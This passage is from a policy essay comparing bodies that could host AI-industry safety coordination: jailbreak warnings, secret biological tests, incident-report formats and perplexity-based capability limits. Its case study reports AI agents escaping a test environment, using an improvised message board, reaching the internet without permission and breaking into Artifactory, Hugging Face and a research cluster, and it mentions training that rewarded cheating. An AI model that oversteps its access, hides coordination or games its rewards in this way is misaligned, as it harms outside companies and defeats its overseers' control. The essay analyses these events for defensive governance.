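| Coordination forum | A few vetted developers | Board of member companies | Strong | Recipients may use material only for agreed purposes | Slow to set up, fast in use | Weak | Urgent warnings |
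| Working group in a consortium | Dozens or hundreds, mostly open | Consensus | Moderate | Contributors license work to the parent | Months to years | Control over its own grades and trademarks | Shared tests |
| Open source foundation | Anyone may contribute | Maintainers decide on code, a board on money | Low, apart from short embargoes | Public licence | Fast for code, slower for formal standards | Control over the project's name | Tools and formats |
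| Alliance of alliances | A few bodies with many companies behind them | Delegates agree, then each alliance approves | Low, because many people see the material | Stays with the members | Slow | None over companies | Matching terms and frameworks |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The whole industry if a law requires it, otherwise volunteers | Board, ideally with government review | Strong for examinations | Public standards, private company records | Slow to found | Strong with legal backing, weak without | Audits and common limits |

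### An urgent warning

Suppose a developer finds on a Friday evening that a short text gets its model to help with cyberattacks, and suspects that the text works on several competitors' models too. The developer has to decide to share the text, choose the recipients and send it securely. Someone at each recipient company then has to act on it over the weekend.

A contract between two developers is a poor host for sharing jailbreaks because it covers only one other company. A broad consortium includes too many recipients. Most members of the NIST consortium, for instance, would have no use for a jailbreak but could leak it. An open source foundation is unsuitable when the text has to stay secret, since its embargoes assume that a fix will soon make publication safe. An alliance of alliances stalls the warning, because members and lawyers have to approve the text before it leaves the sender's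 own alliance. A self-regulatory organisation may deter developers from sharing if the staff who receive the warning can also punish the sender.

A coordination forum is the best host for warning developers about a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has an agreement, verified members and a short list of permitted uses. A warning can still go unread, or the flaw unfixed, because no published rule sets a deadline for either. Warnings also don't reach vulnerable developers outside the forum's six members.

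### The July 2026 attack as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers online. The incident is an imperfect test of the Friday evening scenario because it was not a jailbreak, but OpenAI had learned something every developer running similar tests needed to know.

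The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of these dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supplies the victim's side.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory, its store of software packages | JFrog, which makes Artifactory, hears about the flaw on 6 July |
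| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker, which it had detected earlier that week | Police and the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
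| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its involvement | Everyone |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible almost by accident, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts the first contact on 16 July instead of 17 July, but gives the same date for the discovery, 20 July.

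The public record shows that OpenAI used several ordinary channels. It reported software flaws to JFrog, whose release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face dealt with each other directly. In an update to its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised to keep notifying the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used. Neither that disclosure nor OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a shared industry channel. The FMF does not appear to have published a statement about the attack. Its members may have exchanged warnings in confidence, but there is no public evidence that they did.

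Anthropic seems to have acted on OpenAI's public announcement. It started reviewing its own test records on 23 July after learning of the disclosure, and suspended all cyber evaluations that day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, beginning in April. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review even though Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left internet access available. On 30 July, Anthropic publicly urged other laboratories to make similar reviews in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

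A private warning on 6 July might have started Anthropic's review up to 17 days earlier, but OpenAI could not have sent a useful one. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. Communication first broke down inside OpenAI, and no external host could have fixed that. OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

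Better sharing might have helped more after Hugging Face detected the attack. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation. The published accounts do not give the date Hugging Face found the name. If it had the name by 16 July and could have circulated it privately among developers, OpenAI might have recognised its own server up to four days sooner. That would have mattered because the agents went on attacking OpenAI's research systems and gained administrator access to one cluster on 19 July.

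Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum's agreement could not have covered this clue. A warning exchange also needs a way to receive reports from companies that AI agents attack, even if those companies never see jailbreaks.

Hugging Face also needed help analysing the attack. It tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only afterwards. A forum could keep a list of verified incident responders and arrange for each developer to have a contact on duty who could lift such blocks within about an hour.

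Later cases suggest that notice to victims remained unreliable. Transluce, an outside research group, found that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government archive's website on 28 May and 9 June. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), Transluce told the government on 28 September, about four months after the first attempt. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, and the government found no sign of a successful break-in.

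### A secret biological test that people can trust

Questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon have to stay secret, because they may be hazardous and developers could train on the answers. But others have little reason to trust a developer's announcement that its model passed a secret test if they can't check the result.

Specialists have to write the questions, and someone has to store them and run them on the models. Somebody must then publish a result that outsiders can believe. The hosts fail at different points:

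- An open source foundation fails at storage because its normal way of working is to publish.
- An alliance of alliances also fails at storage, since each member body that holds a copy is another place it can leak from.
- A contract between two developers fails at publication. Each would be grading its main competitor, and they could agree to publish nothing.
- The FMF could write and store the test but would fail to persuade outsiders, because its members would hold the answers to their own exam.
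- A large consortium fails at writing if every participant may see the questions.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop, host and distribute more safety tools. A shared biological test could help developers find their own weaknesses, but they would need a separate set of questions to prove anything to the public.

The best arrangement would probably use an open consortium for the method and a government centre for the questions. The consortium could publish the types of question, the scoring rules and human experts' scores. A few specialists with security clearance would then write the questions, and CAISI or its British counterpart would run them on a system that did not let the developer keep a copy. SAFA could take over some of this work if it hired staff who were independent of the developers and could protect the material.

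Two checks would make the result easier to trust. Before testing, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file that revealed nothing about the questions. An auditor with clearance could later recompute it and confirm that nobody had changed the file after seeing the answers. The evaluator could also compare scores on old and new questions to look for leaks. Suppose a model gets 80% right on 200 old questions but only 55% on 200 new ones judged to be of similar difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so a 25-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It would suggest that the old questions had leaked or that the new ones were harder than judged.

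Developers outside the United States might still distrust an American agency. Two governments could each test the same model with their own questions, without having to share them with each other, and publish whether they reached the same conclusion.

### A common format for incident reports

A reporting format contains no secrets, even if the completed reports do. It needs a host that can publish a draft, get many organisations to use it and keep it up to date. An open source foundation is well suited to this, as is an open standards body such as OASIS, which already maintains a format for describing cyber threats.

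OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised that they were investigating the same attack by comparing credentials, a server name and an account on another company's service. A common format should put such clues in fields that software can compare automatically. It should also record whom the investigators told, and give separate dates for when an event began, when someone detected it, when they identified the cause and when they published. Otherwise, one company might give the date an attack began as the "date of the incident", while another gives the date it discovered the attack.

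Reports also change as investigators learn more. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets and a third party's role. Each report should therefore have a version number and mark which statements are confirmed. A company could then send a short, uncertain report on the first day and correct it later. This would partly answer the FMF's objection that early deadlines force companies to explain an incident before they understand it.

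A contract between developers or a closed forum would fail to get its reporting form adopted, because the authorities and victims who need to read the reports would have had no part in designing the form. The NIST consortium could write a good draft but would have to hand it to another organisation to finish. An alliance of alliances could match existing formats with one another, but its council of delegates would struggle to maintain the software. A developer-run self-regulatory organisation could require its members to use the form, but it would fail at defining an incident, because its members would be deciding what they had to admit.

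Governments will have to define a notifiable incident anyway. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a regulator to which frontier AI developers would have to report incidents rapidly. The announcement followed a review of how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. The government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has yet to define a notifiable incident or how quickly a company must report it. An open format can accommodate several possible definitions by including optional fields for near-misses and for misbehaviour that harmed nobody.

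A company will not be candid, even with a good reporting format, if the report can be used against it. The Australian review recommended exploring limits on how authorities could use voluntary disclosures. The government accepted this recommendation, but its announcement of the new rules did not mention such limits. Developers have reason to care about them, because California sued OpenAI in November and its complaint cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable. Protection for prompt reports should not extend to the underlying conduct, or a company could avoid responsibility by confessing quickly.

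### A common limit on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He wants the limits to rest on "perplexity and other measurements", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He thinks that AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities may then improve faster than methods for monitoring them.

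Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually followed probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores, down to 1 for a perfect predictor, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

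Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. It usually falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so a company can predict roughly when a training run will reach the limit. It also keeps changing after models have mastered ordinary tests. Developers already calculate something like it during training, so measuring it takes little extra work.

Comparing two companies' figures is harder. Suppose two models each give a phrase a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the first model divides the phrase into two tokens and the second divides it into four, their perplexities are 100 and 10, although they predict the phrase equally well. The standard would have to test every model on the same text and measure perplexity per character or byte instead of per token. It would also have to specify the kind of text, because a model trained mainly on computer code will predict code better than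 novels.

Even the published figures need explaining. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These cannot be perplexities, which are never below 1. If they are natural logarithms of perplexity, the perplexities are about 2.5 and less than 2.2, but OpenAI may have used another unit.

A limit on perplexity might also miss dangerous improvements. Pachocki concedes that the score does not directly track the tasks people care about, and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without any change in the score. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a perplexity limit that permitted Sol might well have permitted that model too. OpenAI attributed the model's behaviour partly to later training that rewarded cheating,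 and found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. The "other measurements" would have to cover what a model can do after all its training, with as much reasoning as its developer can provide.

Any host would have to complete five steps:

1. Agree on the measurements and the first limit.
2. Measure every relevant model, including those a company uses only internally.
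3. Check for training runs that the company has not declared.
4. Decide when monitoring has improved enough to raise the limit.
5. Penalise a developer that crosses it early.

Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Altman suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards work promised in the White House Accord. The Accord's signatories could begin the first step, but they have no permanent staff or inspectors to carry out the next two steps.

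A consortium or an open source foundation could write the measuring software and keep some fresh text secret for the tests. Neither could carry out the second step, because neither has the right to enter a company and examine an internal model. The FMF could not do so either unless its members let outsiders do the measuring, since no member will want competitors to watch its training progress. An alliance of alliances might bring in Chinese developers but could not commit them to anything. A contract between two or three developers could provide for inspections and damages, but it would no longer cover every relevant developer once another approached the limit. Any limit that competitors agreed on among themselves could also violate antitrust law.

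Independent evaluators working inside each company are the most plausible way to verify the limit. They could test a saved copy of the model on text its developer had never seen, then compare the result with the training records. They would also need to add up the company's computing use, because a developer could measure one model honestly and train a stronger one elsewhere. Unlike in most tests, developers would have an incentive to make their models look worse than they are, so the evaluators would need to choose which copies to test.

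SAFA could employ or certify these evaluators and decide whether a company had met the conditions for raising the limit. It could not enforce its decision without a law or penalties its members had accepted in advance. The Australian plan shows one way to add legal force. A national regulator could require independent evaluation and updated safety standards from companies operating in its market, and back these requirements with "significant penalties". A regulator in one medium-sized market would probably not stop a leading developer, but several regulators acting together might.

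The deeper disagreement is about who would lose. A common level stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, so the leader gives up the most. Its competitors may suspect that it chose a measure that leaves it room to improve in other ways. Meta's Alexandr Wang has also called for urgent progress on safety and warned about AI that improves itself without constraint, according to Asianet Newsable. That makes discussion with Meta more promising than Mark Zuckerberg's opposition to common standards suggested, but Wang's warning does not commit Meta to accepting a limit.

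### Existing bodies and new ones

Building inside an existing organisation saves time if its members and rules already fit the task, but may not otherwise. For example, an open foundation could set up a mailing list for jailbreaks in a day, but it would then need new admission rules, security checks and confidentiality terms. Setting these up would mean creating something close to a second Frontier Model Forum within the foundation.

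Companies can announce a new organisation quickly. Nvidia and its partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026). Its 27 founding members included Hugging Face and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The alliance could develop tools for defenders, but it could not directly connect victims with OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

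The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation that September, and its founders might have saved some effort by starting there. But a separate launch let Nvidia recruit companies around one purpose while the attack was still in the news. Launching a body separately and moving it to a permanent host a few months later can work if the founders agree early on who will own the name and the code.

A project is more likely to drift from its purpose when it depends on a parent organization with other priorities, as the NIST consortium's members found when the consortium's purpose changed. A charter can slow such a change by fixing the project's purpose, reserving its budget and letting it leave with its name and records. These terms are easiest to get before the project joins, while the parent still wants to attract it. A new organization can also drift, especially if it starts looking for new work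 to justify its staff.

Duplication is the main argument against another warning centre. A developer may already have to consider the FMF, the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, existing industry exchanges and the authorities. The planned AI-ISAC and SAFA could add two more. Each may be justified, but people need to know which one to call in an emergency. The FMF should therefore extend its exchange to victims and other developers before anyone founds a competitor. Enforcing a common limit is different because no existing industry body has the powers to do it. Members would also have good reason to resist giving the FMF those powers, since companies would share less with an organisation that could punish them.

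The FMF warned in May 2026 that institutions would be hard to redesign under pressure after a major incident. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. Its timing supports setting up and testing a modest arrangement now, even if a better organisation might be possible in a few years.

### Dividing the work

No single host can keep warnings secret, develop tools in public and punish companies equally well. One practical option is to leave warnings with the FMF, reporting formats and testing software with an open source foundation, and hazardous questions with government evaluators. An independent standards body could certify auditors and check limits. Each host would keep its own members and rules, but they would have to pass material to one another.

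A developer that finds a flaw that lets agents escape from a common type of test environment would send the technical details to the software's maker and warn other developers through the FMF. It would also tell the authorities if the law required a report. Once the maker had released a fix, the foundation could publish a harmless test that let anyone check their own environment. A jailbreak with no complete fix would stay in the closed exchange, though the foundation might still publish a general test for similar weaknesses.

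These transfers need a few simple interfaces:

- Every flaw needs one reference number that all the hosts use. Software flaws already have such numbers, which let companies recognise that two reports describe the same problem.
- Each item needs a label for who may see it and a date for reviewing that decision. The banks' traffic light labels could serve with little change.
- Each developer and host needs a contact on duty at all hours, with a deputy and the authority to stop a test or reach someone who can.
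- The sender has to approve any public version, but should not be able to block it forever once the danger has passed. An independent reviewer could settle disputes.
- Reports that the law requires need a route separate from the FMF's warnings.

Someone must also track each warning until every affected company has replied. Otherwise the FMF and the software maker may each assume that the other has told the maker's customers. For urgent cases, the FMF's staff would be the natural choice, since they know the developers and already handle confidential material. They could record when each company received the warning, when it tested its own model and when it fixed the flaw. These records would also provide the yearly figures that outsiders now lack.

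Information can still get lost in any transfer between hosts. OpenAI's July response went wrong partly because what one team had seen did not reach the people in charge, even though they worked for the same company. If several hosts share the work, there should therefore be as few of them as the work allows.
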